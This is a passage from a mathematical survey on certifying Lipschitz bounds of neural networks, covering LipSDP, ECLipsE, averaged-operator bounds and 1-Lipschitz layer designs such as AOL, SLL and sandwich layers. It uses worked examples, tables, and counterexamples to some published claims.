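| 100 | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.32 |
| 200 | 19.66 | 19.29 | 20.58 | 19.04 |
| 300 | 19.50 | 18.75 | 20.82 | 18.44 |
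| 400 | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 18.92 |

ECLipsE-Shift was best on all four, with bounds 3% to 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast. Certified radii grow by about the same percentages. On random networks generated with the ECLipsE code, ECLipsE-GC was best instead, with an improvement of 9% at 100 layers of 100 neurons. Raising c from 1 to 1.3 in ECLipsE-SN made the bound worse on these networks. ECLipsE-GC was also faster than ECLipsE-Fast there because it replaces norms with row sums.

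*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP's semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimal bound. Eigenvalue problems suit the gradient methods and graphics processors that machine-learning software already uses, but reaching the optimum can be difficult. Xu and Sivaranjani tested LipDiff, a program of this type, on networks with 50 layers. Its results ranged from about 5 times to 2.6 million times the product bound, so in practice they were useless as certificates.

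### Using a known input region

All of these methods ignore the biases, so none can go below ϑ. Xu and Sivaranjani (2026), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, go further by bounding the local constant in a ball around a given input. In a small ball, many neurons use only part of their activation's graph, and a narrower slope interval [α, β] gives a stronger inequality:

(h − αu)(h − βu) ≤ 0.

The method works through the network layer by layer. A Lipschitz bound for the layers up to a neuron limits how far that neuron's input can move from its value at the centre of the ball. The resulting range determines which slopes are possible. If the whole range is positive, a ReLU neuron's slope is 1, and if the whole range is negative, its slope is 0. The narrower slope intervals tighten the bounds for the next layer.

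For inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, network B's first neuron is always on and its second is always off, so the local bound is 1 instead of 2. If the interval contains 0, both neurons can switch, and the bound remains 2.

The original ECLipsE recursion assumes that every slope interval starts at 0. If α and β are both positive, the inequality for layer k + 1 adds a term to the block for layer k, so the method can no longer eliminate layer k without the next multipliers. The 2026 version solves a more general sequence of small programs and also has a closed-form variant. In the experiments, as the ball shrank, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre, which is the lowest possible value.

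### Other activations and architectures

LipSDP needs a quadratic inequality for each activation, which can come from something other than a slope interval. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), also by Pauli and co-authors, gives such inequalities for GroupSort, its two-element version MaxMin, and Householder activations, which reflect some of their inputs. For these functions, the averaged-operator bound is no better than the product bound.

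Sorting leaves the sum of each group unchanged, so the input and output differences have the same sum within each group. The output difference is also at most as long as the input difference. A certificate can combine these two facts, using a multiplier of either sign for the equality and a non-negative multiplier for the inequality.

If one MaxMin activation replaces the two ReLUs in network A, it receives (x, −x) and returns (|x|, −|x|), and the last layer adds them to give 0. The product bound is still 2, but the extended certificate proves that the Lipschitz constant is 0. It does so because the differences entering the activation always sum to 0, so the differences leaving it also sum to 0.

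Residual networks fit the framework too. For a block x + Gφ(Wx), the output difference is Δ₀ + GΔ₁, which replaces W_mΔ_{m−1} in the quadratic form. For x − 2 ReLU(x), with multiplier t = 2 and ρ = 1, the form is

d² − (d − 2h)² − 4h(d − h) = 0.

The terms cancel completely, which proves a bound of 1, the same as LipLT's.

Fazlyab and colleagues suggest handling convolutions by writing each layer as one large weight matrix. The certificate then has a row for every channel at every pixel, which is impractical for most image networks. In 2023, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer developed an alternative for one-dimensional convolutions. They describe the convolution as a dynamical system that moves along the signal and stores only the last few entries. Each layer then has its own matrix inequality, whose size depends on the number of channels and the kernel length but not on the signal length.

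## One matrix inequality behind many 1-Lipschitz layers

LipSDP and related methods bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained network. Another approach fixes the bound before training. If a layer is nonexpansive for every value of its parameters, any stack of such layers is also nonexpansive. Training can then adjust the parameters freely, and the certified radius is always the margin divided by √2. Researchers have built such 1-Lipschitz layers from rescaled matrices, rotations and differential equations. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) showed that several of these designs satisfy the same matrix inequality.

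### The condition WᵀW ⪯ T

Let W be any matrix and T an invertible diagonal matrix with

WᵀW ⪯ T.

The theorem states that the following two maps are then nonexpansive:

g(x) = W T^(−1/2) x + b,
h(x) = x − 2 W T^(−1) σ(Wᵀx + b).

The map g is a linear layer, which can precede any nonexpansive activation. The map h is a residual layer with its own activation σ, which can be ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid. Each column wᵢ of W contains the incoming weights of one hidden neuron in h, and the neuron's outgoing weights are a negative multiple of the same column.

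The condition implies that every diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is at least ‖wᵢ‖². Since T is invertible, its entries are positive and T^(−1/2) exists. To prove the statement about g, take two inputs x and y and let v = T^(−1/2)(x − y). Then

‖g(x) − g(y)‖² = vᵀWᵀWv ≤ vᵀTv = ‖x − y‖².

This argument works for any positive definite T, but the residual layer needs T to be diagonal because the proof for h uses the entries of T^(−1) as multipliers in the neurons' slope inequalities.

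With one ReLU neuron, h has a simple geometric meaning. Let w be the only column of W and let T = ‖w‖². Where the neuron is off, h returns x unchanged. Where it is on, h returns

x − 2w(wᵀx + b)/‖w‖²,

the mirror image of x in the hyperplane wᵀx + b = 0. The layer therefore folds space along that hyperplane. For w = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

### Five layers as choices of T

Each of the following layers comes from a particular choice of T. Here |WᵀW| is the entrywise absolute value of WᵀW, and the qᵢ are positive trainable numbers.

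| Layer | T | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | ‖W‖² I | Wx/‖W‖ + b |
| Orthogonal layer | I, with WᵀW = I | Wx + b |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ \|WᵀW\|ᵢⱼ | WT^(−1/2)x + b |
| Convex potential layer (CPL) | ‖W‖² I | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b)/‖W‖² |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ \|WᵀW\|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ | x − 2WT^(−1)σ(Wᵀx + b) |

For spectral normalization and CPL, the condition is the definition of the operator norm, WᵀW ⪯ ‖W‖² I. CPL is the residual counterpart of spectral normalization, although it was originally derived from a differential equation. Orthogonal layers and AOL also have residual counterparts, and AOL's is SLL with all the qᵢ equal.

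Both layers need an upper bound on ‖W‖, such as one from Gram iteration. If power iteration underestimates the norm by 1% in each of 50 spectrally normalized layers, the product bound is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, instead of 1.

Orthogonal layers preserve all distances when W is square. If W has more columns than rows, WᵀW = I is impossible, and the usual requirement is WWᵀ = I. Then WᵀW is a projection, which still satisfies WᵀW ⪯ I. There are several ways to generate orthogonal matrices from free parameters:

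- The Cayley transform turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into (I − A)(I + A)^(−1). In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are t and −t, the result is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan t.
- Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the exponential series I + A + A²/2 + ⋯, also with Aᵀ = −A. It keeps five terms during training and twelve afterwards. If A has norm at most 1, the missing terms have norm at most about 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻⁹, respectively.
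- Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) for a free matrix V. This is the map g with W = V and the non-diagonal choice T = VᵀV, which satisfies the condition with equality.

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues estimate how many multiplications each method needs to prepare the weights of a convolution. For c channels, an s × s image and a k × k kernel, the leading terms are c³k⁴ for AOL and SLL, s²c²k² for CPL and s²c³ for the Cayley transform. With 64 channels, a 32 × 32 image and a 3 × 3 kernel, these come to about 21 million, 38 million and 268 million multiplications, respectively. With 512 channels on a 4 × 4 image and the same kernel, AOL and SLL need about 11 billion, while CPL still needs 38 million. A program must repeat this work at every training step but can store the result after training. SOC, however, also applies several convolutions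 to every input, even after training.

### The Gershgorin argument

AOL and SLL avoid computing a norm by using Gershgorin's circle theorem. Under this theorem, every eigenvalue of a square matrix A lies in at least one of the discs with centre Aᵢᵢ and radius Σ |Aᵢⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each disc's radius is at most the absolute value of its centre. If a symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant and has no negative diagonal entries, all its eigenvalues are nonnegative, so it is positive semidefinite.

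For A = T − WᵀW, diagonal dominance with a non-negative diagonal requires

Tᵢᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖² ≥ Σ |wᵢᵀwⱼ|, summed over j ≠ i.

AOL chooses the smallest Tᵢᵢ that satisfies this inequality, which is the sum of row i of |WᵀW|. If column i of W is all zeros, Tᵢᵢ is zero and T^(−1) is undefined. For this case, Araujo and colleagues give a variant of the theorem that sets the corresponding entry of T^(−1) to 0, which removes the neuron.

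SLL applies the same argument after rescaling. If Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/qᵢ, then T − WᵀW and Q(T − WᵀW)Q^(−1) have the same eigenvalues, but the scaling multiplies the off-diagonal entry in row i and column j by qⱼ/qᵢ. Requiring the rescaled matrix to be diagonally dominant gives the formula for SLL. Any positive qᵢ are valid, so training can optimize them along with W. The guarantee depends on using the same qᵢ in the numerators and denominators, which Araujo and colleagues' original code did not do.

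Both formulas ignore the signs of the entries of WᵀW, which can make T larger than necessary. For three unit columns in the plane at 120° to each other, WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, and ‖W‖² = 1.5. AOL gives T = 2I, so the layer has norm √(1.5/2), or about 0.87. Ten square layers that each shrink every direction by this factor would reduce all distances to less than a quarter. Changing the qᵢ in the SLL formula does not help here, because the Gershgorin argument applies equally to |WᵀW|, so every T from the formula also satisfies |WᵀW| ⪯ T. Applying this inequality to the vector (1, 1, 1) shows that the three diagonal entries of T add up to at least 6, compared with 4.5 for spectral normalization.

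### In what sense AOL is almost orthogonal

AOL can adjust each column separately, which spectral normalization cannot. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1/2, spectral normalization gives entries 1 and 1/6, while AOL gives the identity. More generally, whenever the columns of W are perpendicular, T contains their squared lengths, so AOL makes the columns orthonormal.

For other matrices, Araujo and colleagues prove a weaker form of optimality. Let V = WT^(−1/2) be the rescaled matrix. Its distance from having orthonormal columns can be measured by

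tr(I − VᵀV) = Σ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²/Tᵢᵢ),

which is zero exactly when VᵀV = I, given that VᵀV ⪯ I. Each term increases with Tᵢᵢ. Among all T for which T − WᵀW is diagonally dominant with a non-negative diagonal, AOL has the smallest possible Tᵢᵢ in every position, so it minimizes the sum.

The theorem makes the same claim for the Frobenius norm ‖I − VᵀV‖_F. The published proof says that no entry of I − VᵀV shrinks in absolute value when T grows, which is false for the off-diagonal entries. The result is nevertheless correct. The derivative of the squared norm with respect to Tᵢᵢ is 2/Tᵢᵢ² times the i-th diagonal entry of

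WᵀW − WᵀW T^(−1) WᵀW,

and this matrix is positive semidefinite whenever WᵀW ⪯ T.

AOL is optimal only among the diagonally dominant choices. A different diagonal T can satisfy WᵀW ⪯ T and bring V closer to orthogonality. Araujo and colleagues suggest searching for the best such T with a convex program, but consider this impractical for large networks.

### A 2 × 2 example

Let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). With r = q₁/q₂, the SLL formula gives

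T = diag(1 + 1/r, 2 + r).

The matrix T − WᵀW then has rows (1/r, −1) and (−1, r). Its diagonal is positive and its determinant is 0, so the condition holds for every r > 0, and neither entry of T can be any smaller unless the other grows. The larger singular value of WT^(−1/2) is always 1, and the smaller one is

1/√(3 + r + 2/r).

| r | T | Choice | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | diag(2.618, 2.618) | Spectral normalization, CPL | 0.382 |
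| 1 | diag(2, 3) | AOL | 0.408 |
| 1.414 | diag(1.707, 3.414) | SLL | 0.414 |
| 4 | diag(1.25, 6) | SLL | 0.365 |

An orthogonal matrix would have both singular values equal to 1. AOL comes closer to this than spectral normalization does, and r = √2, which gives the two rescaled columns equal length, comes slightly closer than AOL. The example does not contradict the optimality theorem, because only r = 1 makes T − WᵀW diagonally dominant.

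Spectral normalization appears in this family because WᵀW has no negative entries. Setting q to the leading eigenvector of WᵀW, which is (0.618, 1) up to scale, makes both entries of T equal to the largest eigenvalue, 2.618. In the 120° example, the corresponding choice gives the largest eigenvalue of |WᵀW|, which is 2, while that of WᵀW is 1.5.

None of these layers is close to orthogonal. The columns of W are 45° apart, and a diagonal matrix can change their lengths but not the angle between them. Training, however, can also change W itself.

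### A general condition for one hidden layer

Both the linear and the residual layer treat the skip connection in a fixed way: g has none, and h passes x on unchanged. Araujo and colleagues also give a condition for the more general layer

Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b),

again for slopes in [0, 1]. The layer is nonexpansive if there is a diagonal matrix Λ of non-negative multipliers for which the following block matrix is positive semidefinite:

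| | Input difference | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input difference | I − HᵀH | −HᵀG − WΛ |
| Activation difference | −GᵀH − ΛWᵀ | 2Λ − GᵀG |

This is LipSDP's certificate for one hidden layer with a skip connection and a bound of 1.

When the skip connection is the identity (H = I), the top-left block is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero diagonal block must also have zeros in the rest of those rows, so G = −WΛ. If all multipliers are positive, setting T = 2Λ^(−1) gives G = −2WT^(−1), and the remaining block gives WᵀW ⪯ T. So the formula for h is the only one this certificate allows when H = I, apart from neurons with zero outgoing weights.

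With a full skip connection, the scalar function x + g ReLU(x) is nonexpansive only for g between −2 and 0, so the neuron can only subtract. A weaker skip connection also lets it add. For ½x + g ReLU(x), the condition allows g from −1.5 to 0.5, which is exactly the range in which both slopes, ½ and ½ + g, stay between −1 and 1.

Allowing a Lipschitz bound slightly above 1 has a similar effect, because the top-left block is then positive even for H = I. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* gives a residual layer with bound 1.001 whose weights satisfy the certificate but cannot be obtained by rescaling an SLL layer.

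### Why GroupSort fails in the residual layer

The theorem about h requires slopes in [0, 1], so it excludes the absolute value and GroupSort. Both can reverse a difference without shrinking it, and the subtraction in h then adds to the difference instead of reducing it.

Take W = T = I in two dimensions and let σ be the two-neuron GroupSort, which returns the larger input first. The layer x − 2σ(x) maps (0, 0) to itself and (−1, 1) to

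(−1, 1) − 2(1, −1) = (−3, 3).

The distance between the two points triples. The scalar version, x − 2|x|, has slope 3 for negative x.

GroupSort can still be used as a separate activation between layers. It often follows linear layers such as AOL, and it can also follow a residual layer that has ReLU inside. CPL and SLL layers are already nonlinear, but Prach and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that alternating them with two-neuron GroupSort improved performance.

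### Interactions between layers

Bounding each layer separately can make a network much less sensitive than the certificate requires. In network A, both weight matrices have norm √2. Spectral normalization divides each by √2, so the network computes |x|/2 instead of |x|. Its true Lipschitz constant is then ½, although the certified bound is 1.

Adding neurons does not solve the problem. Suppose a network has one input, one output and one hidden ReLU layer, with incoming weights uᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. To compute |x|, the products uᵢvᵢ must add up to 1 over the neurons active for large positive x, and to −1 over those active for large negative x. Hence Σ |uᵢvᵢ| is at least 2. But this sum never exceeds the product bound, which is at most 1 after spectral normalization. A residual layer does not have this limitation, since x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|.

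*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* measures this effect in networks with eight hidden layers, trained to fit a square wave under a Lipschitz bound of 1. Every AOL and orthogonal layer reached at least 99.1% of its own bound, but the steepest slopes found in the complete networks were 77.2% of the bound for AOL and 74.1% for orthogonal layers. Since the individual bounds were almost exact, nearly all the looseness came from multiplying them. SLL reached 99.9% of the bound in this test but only 67.9% when the bound was 10.

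### Sandwich layers

The same paper avoids most of this loss by drawing the boundary between layers in a different place. A sandwich layer puts the activation between two matrices:

s(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ^(−1)Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. To check that s is nonexpansive, use the general condition with H = 0 and Λ = Ψ². Eliminating the input difference leaves

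2Ψ² − 2ΨAAᵀΨ − 2ΨBBᵀΨ = 2Ψ(I − AAᵀ − BBᵀ)Ψ = 0.

The certificate therefore holds with equality. A version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices generates A and B from two free matrices, so ordinary gradient training needs no extra constraints.

When two sandwich layers follow each other, no activation separates the last matrix of one from the first matrix of the next. They merge into a single weight matrix. For a network with m weight matrices and a prescribed Lipschitz bound γ, this gives

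W₁ = √(2γ) Ψ₁^(−1)B₁,
Wₖ = 2Ψₖ^(−1)BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁ for k = 2, …, m − 1,
W_m = √(2γ) B_mA_{m−1}ᵀΨ_{m−1}, with ‖B_m‖ ≤ 1.

Neighbouring weight matrices share the parameters of the activation layer between them. One of them can have a large norm if the other compensates, so the product of the norms may exceed γ. In the square-wave experiment with a bound of 1, this product was 65.9, while the steepest slope found was 99.9% of the bound. With a bound of 10, the steepest slope found was 94.0% of the bound.

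Network A fits this form with γ = 1. If Ψ₁ = I, B₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, B₂ = (1, 1)/√2, and every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix A₁ is ½, the formulas give W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, 1). The network with these weights computes |x| and has a certified bound of 1.

The paper's main theorem is that, with positive multipliers, a feedforward network satisfies LipSDP's condition for γ if and only if its weights have the form above. To show that weights of this form satisfy the condition, the proof splits LipSDP's large matrix into positive semidefinite pieces that each involve two neighbouring layers. For the converse, it starts from weights and multipliers that satisfy the condition, takes the square roots of the multipliers as Ψₖ, and solves for Bₖ and Aₖ one layer at a time.

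In a ReLU network, Ψσ(Ψ^(−1)v + b) equals σ(v + Ψb), so Ψ only rescales the bias and does not enlarge the set of functions the network can compute. It may still affect training. With tanh, Ψ changes the shape of each neuron's activation.

Sandwich layers also inherit LipSDP's limitations, such as its bound of 2 for network B. Convolutional sandwich layers assume circular padding and use a Fourier transform. For a 32 × 32 image, this method requires inverting 544 small complex matrices at every training step.

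### The LDLᵀ construction for deep residual blocks

SLL covers residual blocks with one hidden layer, and sandwich layers cover deep networks without skip connections. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, aim to combine the two. Their residual block has n inner layers:

z₀ = x, zⱼ = σ(Cⱼzⱼ₋₁ + bⱼ) for j = 1, …, n, output Hx + Gzₙ.

The skip connection adds an interaction between the input and the last inner layer, so the matrix in the certificate has extra blocks in two of its corners. The method tests whether this matrix is positive semidefinite by factoring it as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal and D is block-diagonal. The matrix is positive semidefinite if every diagonal block of D is.

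For slopes in [0, 1], multipliers equal to 1 and a prescribed bound ℓ, the first n blocks are

D₁ = ℓ²I − HᵀH, Dⱼ₊₁ = 2I − CⱼDⱼ^(−1)Cⱼᵀ.

The recursion eliminates one layer at a time, as ECLipsE does. But ECLipsE starts with known weights, while this method constructs weights that keep every block positive:

Cⱼ = √2 Vⱼ(aI + VⱼᵀVⱼ)^(−1/2) Dⱼ^(1/2),

where Vⱼ is a free matrix and a is a positive number. To save time, the program replaces the matrix square roots with Cholesky factors, which are triangular and take about an eighth as many operations. Fixing the multipliers at 1 costs little for ReLU, since rescaling the neurons can absorb them, but it restricts the weights for activations such as tanh.

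The construction needs D₁ to be invertible. This rules out an identity skip connection with a bound of 1, so CPL and SLL are not special cases. The last block of D, which determines G, has a more serious problem. The correct formula for this block contains the square of a sum of two terms, one from the skip connection and one from Cₙ, but Juston and colleagues include only the two squares and omit the cross terms.

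A scalar block shows that the omission can invalidate the guarantee. Let ℓ = 1, H = 0.1, C₁ = √0.99, C₂ = 1 and G = 0.99, with no biases. These values satisfy all the published conditions, and the published formula gives a last block of about 0.0001. The correct value is about −0.199. With ReLU activations, the block has slope

0.1 + 0.99 · √0.99 ≈ 1.085

for x > 0, so it is not nonexpansive. Restoring the cross terms would add a part that is linear in G to the condition, and the paper's closed formula for G would have to change. The feedforward version of the construction has H = 0, so the cross terms vanish and its guarantee holds.

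## How the operator view and the algebraic view fit together

Averaged operators come from optimization theory and LipSDP's multipliers from control theory, but the two frameworks describe activations with the same inequality. As before, Δ is the difference between two inputs to an operator R, and ΔR is the difference between the outputs. Squaring the condition for α-averaged operators, ‖ΔR − (1 − α)Δ‖ ≤ α‖Δ‖, and collecting terms gives

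‖ΔR‖² + (1 − 2α)‖Δ‖² ≤ 2(1 − α)⟨Δ, ΔR⟩.

At α = 1, the right-hand side vanishes and R only has to be nonexpansive. At α = ½, the middle term vanishes and leaves

‖ΔR‖² ≤ ⟨Δ, ΔR⟩,

the inequality for firmly nonexpansive operators.

### One multiplier or many

For a layer of ReLUs, let uᵢ be the difference that neuron i receives and hᵢ the difference in its output. The last inequality then reads

Σ hᵢ(uᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0.

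This inequality is the equally weighted sum of the neurons' slope inequalities, and it is the only one LipSDP-Layer uses. LipSDP-Neuron can give each term its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. The weighted sum is non-negative for every choice of multipliers only if each term is non-negative, so with separate multipliers the bound also uses the fact that the activation acts on each neuron separately.

The average of the identity and a 90° rotation shows the difference. It maps (1, 0) to (½, ½), so the two terms are ½ · ½ = ¼ and ½ · (0 − ½) = −¼, and their sum is 0, which firm nonexpansiveness allows. But the second neuron's output changes even though its input doesn't, which can't happen if the activation acts on each neuron separately.

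If each neuron has a slope between 0 and 1, the vector h lies in the box with opposite corners 0 and u. Firm nonexpansiveness places h only in the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to u, which is the smallest ball containing the box. Unequal positive multipliers replace the ball with an ellipsoid through the same corners, and the box is the intersection of all these ellipsoids.

The picture also explains why LipSDP-Network is invalid. In the tanh counterexample by Pauli and colleagues, both neurons receive the same difference, so the box is a square. The inequality that couples the neurons allows only the diagonal of this square, but the neurons have different biases, so they can produce points off the diagonal.

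A single multiplier also covers activations that mix neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that softmax satisfies the inequality with equal weights. LipSDP-Layer therefore remains valid for a hidden softmax layer, while LipSDP-Neuron does not.

### The residual layer as an operator

The theorem of Araujo and colleagues states that x − 2WT^(−1)σ(Wᵀx + b) is nonexpansive if WᵀW ⪯ T and T is diagonal. To prove it with operators, let

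F(x) = WT^(−1)σ(Wᵀx + b), V = WT^(−1/2), S(z) = T^(−1/2)σ(T^(1/2)z + b).

Then F(x) = V S(Vᵀx). The map S rescales each neuron's input and divides its output by the same factor, so its slopes still lie in [0, 1] and S is firmly nonexpansive. The condition WᵀW ⪯ T is equivalent to ‖V‖ ≤ 1. For two inputs with difference Δ,

‖ΔF‖² = ‖VΔS‖² ≤ ‖ΔS‖² ≤ ⟨VᵀΔ, ΔS⟩ = ⟨Δ, ΔF⟩,

so F is firmly nonexpansive too. The theorem follows because

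‖Δ − 2ΔF‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 4(⟨Δ, ΔF⟩ − ‖ΔF‖²) ≤ ‖Δ‖².

The published proof takes the same two steps with block matrices. The operator version shows how the theorem's two layers are linked, because V is the weight matrix of the linear layer. It also shows where the proof needs T to be diagonal, since otherwise S can mix neurons and may no longer be firmly nonexpansive. If T is a multiple of the identity, the proof works for any firmly nonexpansive σ, including softmax.

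A smaller step gives a stronger property. For 0 ≤ λ ≤ 2,

x − λF(x) = (1 − λ/2) x + (λ/2)(x − 2F(x)),

so the layer is λ/2-averaged. With a single ReLU and w = 1, λ = 1 gives min(x, 0), which is firmly nonexpansive, and λ = 2 gives −|x|, which is only nonexpansive.

F is also the gradient of a convex function, Σ γ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ)/Tᵢᵢ with γ′ = σ, so each layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* describes the convex potential layer this way. In that layer, T = ‖W‖² I, so all neurons share one step size, whereas a general diagonal T gives each neuron its own.

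*Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) starts from the differential equation ẋ = −F(x). Its solutions never move apart if ⟨Δ, ΔF⟩ ≥ 0 for every pair of points. But a network layer takes a finite step, so it needs the stronger inequality. For example, if F rotates the plane by 90°, then ⟨Δ, ΔF⟩ = 0 and the exact solutions circle the origin at constant distances from each other, but the step x − λF(x) multiplies every distance by √(1 + λ²).

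Steps below 2 are useful when an algorithm applies the network repeatedly. Ten layers with λ = 1.5 each have α = ¾, so by the composition rule the whole stack is averaged with α = 30/31. Sherry and colleagues train an averaged network to remove noise from images and use it to sharpen blurred ones. Their algorithm alternates between the network and a gradient step that brings the image closer to the blurred measurement. If the gradient step is small enough, the combination is averaged with a constant below 1, so the iteration converges to a fixed point if one exists, which a nonexpansive network alone would not guarantee.

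The full step λ = 2 allows layers that smaller steps do not. With one ReLU, w = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)), the two-neuron GroupSort. This map has α = 1, so no stack of layers with λ < 2 can compute it. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* uses such maxima and minima to prove that residual networks of fixed width can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. For d inputs from a closed and bounded set, width d + 3 is enough if the depth can grow and suitably constrained linear maps separate the residual layers.

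### LipSDP and θ with one hidden layer

LipSDP-Layer and θ use the same fact about ReLU, firm nonexpansiveness, but they do not always give the same bound. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer looks for the smallest ρ for which some t ≥ 0 satisfies

ρ‖Δ₀‖² − ‖W₂h‖² ≥ 2t⟨h, W₁Δ₀ − h⟩ for all Δ₀ and h.

ul Abdeen and colleagues derive LipSDP from the S-procedure, a general method for proving that one quadratic expression is non-negative wherever certain others are. It subtracts non-negative multiples of the other expressions and checks that the remainder is never negative. In general, this test can fail even when the claim is true.

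With only one other expression, the test is exact as long as that expression is positive somewhere. This result is known as the S-lemma. Here the expression is ⟨h, W₁Δ₀ − h⟩, which is positive for h = ½W₁Δ₀ whenever W₁Δ₀ is not zero. The smallest ρ is therefore the largest value of ‖W₂h‖² over all h and all Δ₀ of length 1 with

‖h‖² ≤ ⟨W₁Δ₀, h⟩.

Each of these pairs comes from some firmly nonexpansive activation. Let u = W₁Δ₀. The inequality implies ‖2h − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so some matrix Q with norm at most 1 maps u to 2h − u. The linear activation ½(I + Q) is then firmly nonexpansive and maps u to h.

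For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer gives exactly the largest Lipschitz constant that the network could have with any firmly nonexpansive activation. Combettes and Pesquet proved that θ is a valid bound for all of these activations, so LipSDP-Layer cannot exceed θ.

It can be smaller. For W₁ with diagonal entries (3, ½) and W₂ with diagonal entries (½, 3), the bounds are:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
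| Product bound | 9 |
| θ | 5.25 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.625 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.5 |

An activation that replaces both neurons' values with their average attains a Lipschitz constant of 4.625. W₁ triples changes in the first neuron, the averaging passes them on to the second neuron, and W₂ triples them again. ReLU cannot pass changes between neurons because it acts on each one separately. LipSDP-Neuron uses this fact to get the true constant, 1.5, with multipliers ¼ and 9.

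θ is larger than LipSDP-Layer here because it adds ½‖W₂W₁‖ and ½‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖, and the worst activation cannot reach both maxima with the same input change. In a network with one input and one output, it can, and the two bounds are equal.

With several multipliers, the S-lemma no longer applies, and LipSDP-Neuron can exceed the pattern bound ϑ. In the earlier example with three neurons at 120° to each other, LipSDP-Neuron, LipSDP-Layer and θ are all about 1.06, while ϑ is 1.

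### The order in deeper networks

No published theorem appears to establish whether LipSDP or θ is tighter for deeper networks. Fazlyab and colleagues found in experiments that LipSDP-Neuron was tighter on their MNIST networks. For activations with slopes in [0, 1], however, the order follows from two known facts. Semidefinite programs have duals, and Combettes and Pesquet's theorem holds in any Hilbert space, not only for ordinary vectors.

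The dual of LipSDP-Layer is a maximization problem with the same optimal value, ρ. The two values agree because large enough multipliers and a large enough ρ make LipSDP's matrix strictly positive definite. The unknown in the dual is a positive semidefinite matrix, which we can write as FFᵀ. Let Fₖ be the rows of F that belong to layer k, with F₀ for the input. The dual then maximizes ‖W_mF_{m−1}‖_F² subject to ‖F₀‖_F = 1 and

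‖Fₖ‖_F² ≤ ⟨WₖFₖ₋₁, Fₖ⟩ for every hidden layer k.

The inner product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the Euclidean length of the vector of its entries.

Each constraint is the inequality for firmly nonexpansive operators, with matrices in place of vectors. As with one hidden layer, some firmly nonexpansive operator therefore maps WₖFₖ₋₁ to Fₖ and zero to zero. The matrices F₀, …, F_{m−1} behave like the differences in a network that processes several columns at once, with an activation that may also mix the columns. Applying Wₖ to every column has the same operator norm as applying it to one, and the same is true of products of the weights. The network with several columns therefore has the same θ as the original, and Combettes and Pesquet's theorem gives

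‖W_mF_{m−1}‖_F ≤ θ.

Hence √ρ ≤ θ at every depth. LipSDP-Neuron can choose equal multipliers within each layer, so it is never worse than LipSDP-Layer. The full order is

L(f) ≤ ϑ ≤ LipSDP-Neuron ≤ LipSDP-Layer ≤ θ ≤ product bound.

The order confirms that the values of θ listed in Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE experiments are wrong, since they lie below LipSDP-Layer's.

The order holds only if LipSDP is applied to the whole network and the solver reaches the minimum. If we split network A into its two layers and multiply their bounds, we get 2, which is larger than θ = 1.

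The ECLipsE-Fast bound can be smaller or larger than θ, because the method satisfies LipSDP's condition without finding the best multipliers. For W₁ with diagonal entries (1, 0.8) and W₂ = (0, 1), it gives 0.857, while θ is 0.9. On network A, it gives √2, which is worse than θ. Syed and Hu add a free constant c that removes this disadvantage in networks with one hidden layer. Varying c in these networks covers every possible shared multiplier, so the bound equals the LipSDP-Layer bound at the best c, or approaches it as c tends to 2.

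### What each bound uses

The table compares the bounds for activations with slopes in [0, 1]. Every row except the true constant is computed without the biases, so none of these methods can determine which activation patterns an input can produce. The third column lists what else they leave out.

| Bound | What it uses about the activation | What else it ignores | Cost for m layers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
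| Product bound | Nonexpansive | How layers line up; that slopes are not negative | m norms | 2 | 2 |
| θ | Firmly nonexpansive | That neurons act separately; that all terms share one input change | m(m + 1)/2 norms | 1 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Firmly nonexpansive | That neurons act separately; later weights when choosing a multiplier | m norms of recursively built matrices | 1.41 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Layer | Firmly nonexpansive | That neurons act separately | Semidefinite program, one multiplier per hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
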